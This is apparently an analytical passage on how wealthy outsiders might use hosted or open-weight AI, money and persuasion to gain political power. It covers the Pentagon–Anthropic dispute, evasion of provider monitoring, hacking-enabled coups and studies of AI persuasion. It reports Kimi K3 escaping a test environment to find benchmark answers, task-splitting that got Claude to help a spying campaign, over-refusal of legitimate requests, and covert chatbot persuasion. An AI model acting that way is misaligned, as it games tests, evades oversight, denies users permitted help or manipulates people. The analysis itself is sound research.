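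The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Katsas noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025, and acted only when the contract talks broke down. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) gives his reasoning at length. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act did not authorise the designation, so she did not decide the free speech question.

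Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a technology trade association article, warns that the ruling leaves every contractor less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. According to Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, the judges relied on a dictionary at key points, although Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The Pentagon has meanwhile gone ahead without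 Claude, and in September it was preparing to have all its classified AI work on other systems by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

### What a private customer could do

A private customer who objected to a provider's limits would have much less leverage than the Pentagon. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic's sales to thousands of other companies, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A billionaire can withdraw only their own spending and perhaps persuade some friends to do the same. A private person also cannot invoke the Defense Production Act. They could sue, but the provider's lawyers wrote the contract, and the customer would probably have to show that the provider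 had broken it.

The private customer is better off in one respect, because it can probably switch developers faster. The Pentagon needed more than six months to replace Claude because the model was embedded in classified systems that only a few suppliers have clearance to serve. A private office that uses models through an ordinary API could probably switch in days or weeks, if another developer accepted it as a customer.

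An outsider with friends in government might get them to press a developer not to cut it off. If the September ruling stands, an official could hint that a developer which cuts off a favoured company will lose its federal work. The 2018 act covers risks to government information systems, so the threat would be most credible if the outsider were a contractor whose product ran on those systems. It would be harder to use on behalf of a billionaire's private political project, though a developer that feared years of litigation might give in without going to court.

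### How the check can fail

A harmful project can consist almost entirely of ordinary tasks. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign against roughly 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers broke the operation into small, innocent-looking jobs and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm. Monitoring systems can look for the technical traces of hacking, but a political project may leave none, because customers legitimately ask for help with legal research, speechwriting, donor lists and share purchases every day. The whole plan may even be lawful, in which case the provider's own terms might give it no ground to suspend the customer, even if it fully understood the plan.

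A customer who uses several providers is even harder to detect, because each provider sees only part of the work. The customer can give the most sensitive part to the most permissive model, which might refuse only about one request in a hundred, based on the *PowerBench* figures. The customer can also keep a downloadable model in reserve.

Intermediaries can hide customers from the developer. A consultancy or software company that builds a product on someone else's model may send all its clients' work through one account, so the developer sees only the company. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that a single reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed their traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Developers can require intermediaries to screen their clients, but then they depend on the intermediaries to do it well.

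Even successful detection may come too late. After noticing the spying campaign in mid-September 2025, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent and banning accounts as it found them. In ten days, 228,000 agents would do about 55 million hours of work, as much as 30,000 employees do in a year. Cutting off a customer stops further work, but the customer keeps the documents, software and plans the agents have already produced. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved its recordings off Microsoft's servers soon after the first article, weeks before Microsoft disabled anything.

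All this assumes that the provider wants to stop the customer. If the evidence were ambiguous, few companies would suspend a customer worth $10 billion a year. Some evidence suggests that developers will give up money on principle. Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in sales to Chinese-controlled firms, and it risked a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. But both sums are far below $10 billion, and OpenAI took over the Pentagon's business the same day.

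A provider whose leaders shared the customer's aims could ignore the customer's misuse of a model, or even help with it. Developers already make special versions of their models for favoured customers. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. That was sensible, but a developer could use the same procedure to give a political ally a model with fewer refusals and no monitoring, possibly without anyone outside the company knowing.

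### Who checks the developers

Hegseth mainly complained that revocation gives private companies too much power, and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, takes a milder view on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses. An article in Lawfare similarly questions where a company would get the authority to issue a document like Anthropic's constitution.

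The charge that Anthropic held a veto is weak in this case. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and the Pentagon did find others. Anthropic could decide what its own product could be used for, but it could not stop the military from buying surveillance or weapons software elsewhere. It had also stated its limits in a contract that the Pentagon's platform partners accepted, rather than imposing them in the middle of an operation.

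The complaint has more force for private customers. A suspended political party may get no hearing and no explanation of the evidence against it. If the suspension came a week before an election, a successful appeal a month later would come too late to help the party in that election. Anthropic excludes Chinese-controlled firms based on their ownership rather than their conduct, so some harmless businesses must have lost access too.

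Refusals can also protect people who already hold power. In the *PowerBench* tests, models refused about one in seven requests to reduce another party's power even when the user stood to gain none, and citizens trying to remove a corrupt ruler might make such a request. Liu and colleagues found a more pronounced form of this problem in Chinese-developed models, which refused requests to organise collective action more readily than requests to express an opinion, even when the action was peaceful and supported the government. A rule meant to stop a power grab could hinder protests against one if a developer wrote the rule badly or under political pressure.

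How much either danger matters depends on how many developers sell comparable models. If five do, a customer who loses access to one can move to another, so revocation does little to harm innocent customers or stop guilty ones. If one developer is far ahead, revocation becomes a strong check on outsiders, but it also lets that developer decide which companies and parties may use the best AI. An independent appeals body could limit that power, but to judge whether a suspension was fair, its members would have to read prompts that the customer expected to keep private.

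## What open-weight models change

A customer who fears suspension can run an open-weight model instead and keep using it indefinitely.

### What a user gains

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the trade-off in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can host an open-weight model privately, send no data back to the developer, adapt the model to their own tasks and pay only for computing. The developer cannot change or withdraw their copy. But once the weights are public, the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor the work, ban a user or repair a weak safeguard.

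A user who has a model's weights can often weaken its built-in refusals, and some models have few to begin with. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI gave tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

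A developer can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, removed material on cyberattacks before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5 per cent of tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The earlier Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had promised for July, solved 33.3 per cent. The cuts therefore lowered the new model's score by about a tenth, but it still scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3.

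Open-weight models may help a political outsider more by keeping their work private than by not refusing requests. Most political work is lawful, and a hosted model would help with it anyway. But the provider's records could reveal an outsider's whole plan if a court demanded them or an employee leaked them. An outsider who runs the model on their own hardware decides what records to keep and avoids the risk of a whistleblower at the provider.

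Some open-weight models come with licence conditions. Willison (2026) quotes a clause in K3's licence that requires certain businesses selling access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months. This clause would not affect a billionaire's private office, and a licence is unlikely to deter anyone planning a coup.

### What the user still needs

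The user has to supply the chips, electricity, engineers and data that a provider normally includes in the price. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. Most of the parameters take up four bits, or half a byte, each, so the model fills at least 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than any single AI chip holds. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more AI chips with fast connections between them. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so its needs should be about the same.

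The table shows the estimated yearly cost of one such installation and of enough installations to run 228,000 agents, the number that $10 billion would buy for a year at $5 an hour each. The estimates assume that an accelerator rents for $3 an hour including electricity, 64 accelerators can run 500 agents at 35 tokens a second each, and an engineer costs $300,000 a year.

| | One installation | 456 installations |
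|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 64 | 29,184 |
| Agents running at once | 500 | 228,000 |
| Rent | $1.7 million | $767 million |
| Engineers | 5, for $1.5 million | 200, for $60 million |
| Total | $3.2 million | $827 million |
| Cost per agent | $6,400 | $3,600 |

The number of agents per installation is the least certain assumption. If each installation ran only 250, the hardware cost per agent would double. Even so, the larger workforce would cost far less than $10 billion, partly because the outsider pays no seller's margin and partly because the model is weaker than the best ones on sale.

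At an assumed $50,000 per chip, the chips would cost about $3.2 million for one installation and $1.5 billion for all 456. If each chip drew two kilowatts, including its share of cooling, one installation would need 128 kilowatts, roughly as much as a hundred American homes, and all 456 would need 58 megawatts. An outsider could put one installation in an ordinary commercial building without attracting much attention, but the full set would need a data centre and the cooperation of a power company.

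Small users would often save money by letting someone else host the model. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, and Willison found seven providers already selling access to K3, most of them at the same price. At that price, the output of an agent writing 35 tokens a second would cost $1.89 an hour, while renting 64 accelerators would cost $192 an hour. Renting the accelerators becomes cheaper only above about 100 agents, or about 190 if the five engineers' pay is included. Hosts also charge for input tokens, which would lower both thresholds somewhat. A group running 20 agents would still pay more to rent accelerators than to use a host, and its reason for doing so would be secrecy.

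That group could choose a smaller model instead. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A few people with good desktop computers might therefore be able to run models about as capable as the best ones from a year earlier.

When an outsider runs a downloaded model, its own engineers have to catch unwanted behaviour as well as keep the machines running, and any of them could become a whistleblower. Moonshot AI warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and Constantin reports that in August the model escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The outsider would also have to buy or collect private data about voters, officials or rival companies, because the model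 comes without it.

### How far behind open models are

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two meanings of the capability lag. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the best models were at the laggard's current level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the laggard will take to reach today's best. Published figures usually give the backward-looking gap, because the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

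In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its general index of capability, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated the average lag at around three months.

The newest comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), gives similar results for the best open model. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Moonshot AI had released K3.1 Pro's weights about a month earlier. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 per cent and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent. But the model trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a broader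 measure, the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Other open models compete more on price. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run of AISI's hacking tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Mistral, a French developer, charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, about a seventh of K3's price. Mistral describes Large 4 as the best open model for cybersecurity, finance and manufacturing.

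Open-weight models seem to lag somewhat further behind closed ones in hacking, the ability that matters most for sabotage. In mid-2026 AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. AISI also had both models attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was released.

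AISI concluded that the gap in hacking ability was narrowing, because open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. But the US government's evaluators at CAISI still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, its successor, GLM-5.3, was the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October 2026, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the difference between their estimates doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

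### Why the lag could shrink or grow

Most developers of open models have much less computing power than their closed rivals. Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Developers can make up for part of this gap through distillation, in which they send many questions to a stronger model, collect the answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. This lets them copy behaviour that the stronger model's developer paid a lot to discover.

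Distillation takes fairly little data. Researchers distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with around 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. In February, Anthropic accused three companies, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of using fraudulent accounts. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3 per cent, and 62.1 per cent on PhD-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5 per cent. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8 per cent on the science questions, so distillation can't transfer all of a large model's knowledge to a small one.

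Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the computing needed several-fold, but not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than on other work, and developers still need expensive trial-and-error training to get good reasoning across many kinds of task. The newsletter Interconnects attributes relatively little of Kimi K3's performance to distillation, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training environments. If that is right, catching every fraudulent account would lengthen the lag only slightly. Frontier developers could prevent distillation more reliably by keeping their best models to themselves, but honest customers would lose access too.

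Automated AI research could make open models' lag much more serious. A frontier developer can run more copies of better models to speed up its own research, so it might pull ahead even if its share of the world's chips stayed the same. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. In Davidson and colleagues' scenario, software improvements produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in four months. An open model four months behind at the end of that period would be missing all of that progress, and open developers might need years to catch up to where the frontier was then.

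The lag also depends on whether a few companies keep publishing weights. Meta argued for open models in 2024 but later moved towards closed ones, and Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was doing the same. If the leading Chinese developers followed, outsiders would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind.

### Wider access and its limits

Open weights can spread power because people can use them without a frontier developer's permission. An opposition party that lost access to a hosted model could continue its work on a downloaded one. A newspaper could use one to study leaked documents without showing them to a company that might have an interest in the story. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that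 a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more.

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, as saying that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Small organisations can therefore afford AI labour that only large ones could have bought from a frontier developer.

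When a model's weights are open, a billionaire and a newspaper can both use it, but the billionaire can run far more copies and no longer depends on a provider that might object. Open weights do more to protect a small organisation from an AI developer than from a richer opponent who uses the same model.

Equal access can also favour attackers. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls Delangue's argument overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. For example, software makers sometimes publish the code that repairs a flaw before they send the update to users, who remain exposed until it arrives. According to Epoch AI's list of its open-model research, an October 2026 study used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

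### From disruption to lasting rule

Mythos led some people to argue that freely available hacking ability will reduce the number of people needed to carry out a coup. For that to happen, open-weight models would have to match Mythos at hacking, and a small group would have to turn the disruption from cyberattacks into lasting power.

The first step is plausible and could happen soon. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so a lag of six to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent in October or November. However, AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos made. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro, released during those months, remains behind the best closed models at exploiting flaws, though some of those models are newer than the first Mythos. It is also unclear how well any of these models would perform against a defended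 target, since AISI's simulated networks had no defenders.

The case that disruption could lead to rule is much weaker, because governing a country takes many more people than attacking its systems. Suppose AI reduced a hacking team from 50 people to five, while lasting rule still required 2,000 officers and officials to cooperate. The attack would need 90 per cent fewer people, but the takeover as a whole would need only about 2 per cent fewer. Cutting off the networks would silence the plotters' opponents, but it would also make it harder for the plotters to tell soldiers and officials that they have won.

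Disruption by hacking would help plotters more if they already had supporters in the army. A few hours without telephones or reliable news might stop commanders loyal to the government from contradicting a false announcement, and the plotters could then rely on their military allies. A prolonged blackout might help the existing government more than the plotters, because a president can use it to justify emergency powers that an outsider doesn't have.

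A group might also threaten repeated attacks to extract concessions without trying to govern. If each attack cost $1,000, the group could launch new ones as defenders blocked the old ones. That would give it influence over some decisions, but the state would still have its police and army, and a strong reason to use them against the group.

The argument would be much stronger in a country that relied on autonomous weapons. Davidson and colleagues describe a hacker who disables some military AI systems and takes control of others during a constitutional crisis whose outcome is uncertain. The attack would give the plotters military force of their own, so they would need fewer soldiers, but they would have to keep control of the machines while the military's engineers tried to recover them. An open-weight model would probably be a poor tool for this, because the military could use a stronger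 model to protect its systems.

### The remaining points of control

Government restrictions on chip sales affect the developers of open models more than their users. American export controls limit the computing power of Chinese developers, although Epoch AI notes that they may obtain more by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Stricter enforcement might delay Moonshot's next Kimi model, leaving outsiders who rely on it further behind the frontier. It would do little to stop an American billionaire from buying 64 accelerators for $3.2 million, which would be harder to notice than an order for 29,184.

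An outsider who rents chips again depends on a supplier. The cloud company knows who is paying and how much computing they use, even if it cannot read their work, and it can end the contract. A suspended customer would still have a copy of the weights and could restart on another company's machines. This would be easy with one installation but very hard with 456, because customers with long contracts already hold much of the large cloud capacity. Customer checks are therefore most useful against the largest users. For these checks to work, cloud companies would have to find out who ultimately owns each customer, because a billionaire could divide 456 installations among 50 shell companies.

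Defenders can also use the capability lag to prepare, as Project Glasswing allowed its partners to do. But as the Firefox attacks show, defenders lose some of that time if they publish patches before users can install them. A hospital with old equipment may not be able to install them at all.

Governments could test open models for dangerous abilities before their developers publish the weights. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risk but does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web. A government that finds a problem after release can only strengthen its defences and pursue the people who misuse the model.

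## Turning money into political influence

An outsider with plenty of AI labour, whether the AI is hosted or downloaded, still needs people in office to do what the outsider wants. In the United States, a fortune can bring political power through donations, advertising, media ownership, lobbying and appointment to office. AI makes some of these steps much cheaper and hardly affects others.

### From a donation to a decision

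An American can give a candidate no more than $3,500 per election. But a super PAC, a political committee that is formally independent of the candidates it supports, can accept any amount (Cameron, 2026, *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms*). AI changes little at this step. It could help a donor compare hundreds of races, but anyone with $400 million to give can already hire good analysts to do this.

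With AI, a campaign can make a different video for each group of voters without actors or a film crew, and can make fake footage of an opponent speaking. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released an advertisement in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, spoke a sentence that the real Schumer had said to a news outlet but not on camera. Campaigns still have to pay to show their videos, which usually costs far more than making them. Political groups can also mislead people without AI. During the 2026 Senate race in Texas, Elon Musk's super PAC used a debate clip that stopped mid-sentence in a post about a candidate's views on the border.

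Media ownership costs more than donations, but its influence lasts longer. Musk paid $44 billion for Twitter, now X, in 2022, about a hundred times what he gave to politics in the 2026 elections. The owner of a platform decides how it ranks posts, including between elections. AI also gives owners a chatbot that talks to each user separately. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on X, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*).

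Lobbying probably gains the most from cheap AI labour. Agents can read every bill, draft amendments and prepare a separate argument for each legislator. But rival lobbyists can use agents too, and officials will not have more time to listen, so access to them becomes more valuable. Large donors tend to get that access. In Texas, Elon Musk gave $5 million to the governor, Greg Abbott. Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, sued for unredacted copies of more than 1,000 pages of communications between Musk and Abbott's office. A judge ruled for her in October, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

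An outsider who is appointed to office gains some formal authority. AI can't get anyone appointed, but it can help an appointee and a few staff review contracts, regulations and personnel files that would otherwise take hundreds of people to read.

### The 2026 midterm elections

In 2026, 100 people accounted for 64 per cent of outside groups' spending, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks political money. Cameron cites a New York Times count in which 20 people put more than $2 billion into federal races.

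Elon Musk was the largest donor in the 2026 midterms. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) puts his giving at $445.6 million up to 14 October, nearly three times as much as the next donor. *Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas* (Barrett, 2026) gives a higher total. Musk spent more than $200 million of this supporting the Republican Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race. Paxton lost to James Talarico, the first Democrat to win a Senate race there since 1988. The Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

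Musk was spending against well-funded opponents. Talarico raised $64 million in the third quarter, compared with Paxton's $18 million, and Mesa reports that outside groups backing Paxton accounted for about $239 million of more than $500 million in advertising. Money given directly to a candidate also buys more advertising, because American broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rates shortly before an election but can charge super PACs the market price. Musk's involvement may even have lost Paxton votes. Talarico told voters in the last days of the race that Musk was "trying to buy Texas".

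Super PACs funded by the AI industry spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws, got $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and large sums from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won the seat.

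The two networks fought harder over a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a friendlier candidate. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October the networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

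### The 2024 election and DOGE

Two years earlier, Musk had given about $291 million, and his candidate, Donald Trump, won the presidency. Trump then put him in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new unit meant to cut spending and staff. Musk was an insider because he already owned xAI at the time of both elections. But anyone equally rich could have given the same money, so both elections are useful evidence about outsiders.

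DOGE gave Musk access that no lobbyist has. On his first day in office, Trump ordered agencies to give DOGE full access to their unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. Its staff got into the Treasury's payment system, federal personnel records and Social Security data. They helped dismantle USAID, the foreign aid agency, and push tens of thousands of civil servants out of their jobs. One DOGE engineer also used a language model to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica found in June 2025 that the model had sometimes got a contract's value badly wrong.

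Others could still overrule Musk. The White House told a court that he was only an adviser, with no authority to make government decisions himself. As a "special government employee" he could work no more than 130 days a year. In March 2025, after complaints from his cabinet, Trump said that department heads, not Musk, would decide whom to dismiss. Judges also blocked some of DOGE's access to data, although the Supreme Court restored its access to Social Security records in June.

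Musk lost his post and much of his influence within seven months of the election he had helped to pay for. He left at the end of May 2025. Within a week he and Trump were quarrelling in public over a tax and spending bill, and Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. By November the head of the federal personnel office was saying that DOGE no longer existed as a central organisation. Musk and Trump later made up, and in October 2026 Trump awarded Musk the National Medal of Science.

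### Why neither election isolates the effect of money

The election results do not show that Musk's money worked in 2024 or failed in 2026, because nobody can observe the same elections without him. Many incumbent parties around the world lost votes in 2024, and Kamala Harris's campaign and its allies outspent Trump's, so Trump might well have won anyway. In 2026 Musk backed the president's party in a midterm, when that party usually loses seats.

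Winning and losing are also crude measures of what a donor's spending achieved. Spending that adds two points to a candidate's margin looks wasted if the candidate still loses by three, while spending that has no effect looks decisive if the candidate wins by one. Donors also tend to choose close races or likely winners, so even across many races it can be hard to separate the effect of money from the reasons for giving it. Musk's donations are harder still to assess because he also campaigned for Trump in person and posted constantly on a platform he owned.

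### Whether the rich get the policies they want

Another way to measure the influence of money is to look at policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether each change happened within four years. They estimated support for each change among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and measured interest groups' positions on it.

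On their own, average citizens' preferences predicted policy quite well. But when Gilens and Page put all three groups into one statistical model, average citizens' preferences had a coefficient of 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. The near-zero coefficient means that support from average citizens made almost no difference once the model accounted for the other groups. Several news outlets reported that the findings showed America was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page did not draw that conclusion.

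The main problem is that affluent and average Americans mostly want the same things, so it's hard to separate their influence. The correlation between their preferences was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir (2015) simulated data with the same properties and gave average citizens a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20 per cent of trials, Gilens and Page's method still produced an estimate of essentially no influence for average citizens. Their original model also explained less than a tenth of the variation in policy outcomes.

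Bashir then found that average citizens got their way in 47 per cent of the 185 cases in which the two groups were on opposite sides. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) cites a similar result from the political scientists Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, who found that the rich and the middle agree more than 90 per cent of the time, and that the rich win only slightly more often when they disagree. Peter Enns argues in *Relative policy support and coincidental representation* that even when the two groups' preferences differ, policy can end up about where it would if politicians followed the middle. More recently, a paper quoted in the blog post *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026) concluded that the data cannot support headlines such as "Rich people rule!".

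The critics have shown that the near-zero estimate is unreliable, but the 47 per cent figure may overstate average citizens' influence. When average citizens and the affluent disagreed, average citizens favoured the status quo more often. Most proposed changes fail whoever supports them, so some of average citizens' victories may have required no influence.

These studies provide little evidence about billionaires. People at the 90th percentile are mostly well-paid professionals, and the data end eight years before court rulings allowed super PACs. The studies also cover only proposals that pollsters asked about, so they miss anything that a powerful person kept off the agenda altogether.

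### What campaigns can do to voters

Experiments can isolate the effect of campaign persuasion because researchers randomly choose who receives it. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, most of them on mail, phone calls and home visits. Their best estimate was that campaign contact had zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. They had less evidence on television and online advertising, but guessed that its effect was also zero.

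Campaigns may have trouble persuading voters in general elections because most voters already know which party they prefer and have heard the main arguments by election day. When campaigns contacted people many months before an election, they often changed people's survey answers at first, but the effect faded before the vote. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. It also sometimes worked in general elections when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side spent heavily on finding voters who might switch.

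Campaign spending can still get more supporters to vote, as Musk's super PAC tried to do in Texas. But buying more advertisements to win a general election is one of the least effective ways for a billionaire to use money in politics.

### Persuasion by AI in experiments

AI might be more persuasive than a leaflet or a campaign volunteer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. Instructing models to supply facts and evidence worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

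These results are fairly good news for outsiders who lack the best models. Ten times as much training computation increased persuasion by only about 1.6 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues gained more by having the persuading model write at least 12 replies at each turn and training a second model to pick the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, 8-billion-parameter open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as one version of GPT-4o. But the second model was also a version of GPT-4o, so the method still depended on a frontier developer. Using personal information about the listener never added more than one point, which suggests that an outsider would gain little from buying detailed files on voters for this purpose.

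Chatbots have smaller effects when people are choosing between candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that favoured either Harris or Trump. A conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that people are easier to persuade when they have no party labels to guide them.

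By 2026, AI could beat expert human persuaders in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Its advantage seems to come from speed. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. A model limited to human length and speed lost its lead. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

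AI also makes this kind of persuasion cheap. Six replies of 294 words come to about 2,400 tokens, which cost less than four cents at Kimi K3's price of $15 per million output tokens. A canvasser paid $20 an hour would cost $4.67 for the same 14-minute conversation. Ten million AI conversations would cost about $360,000, less than a thousandth of what Musk gave in 2026, though it would be hard to get ten million people to take part.

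### Persuasion by AI in ordinary use

Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who had not set out to discuss politics. They built a platform on two models they had not developed, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, as an outsider with purchased access could. After 3,160 registered voters had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third also used the unmodified chatbot but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

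Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. For a proposal that the government pay everyone $1,500 a month, this corresponds to a change in support of about 1 percentage point from the hidden persuasion, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and about 21 points from the open conversation.

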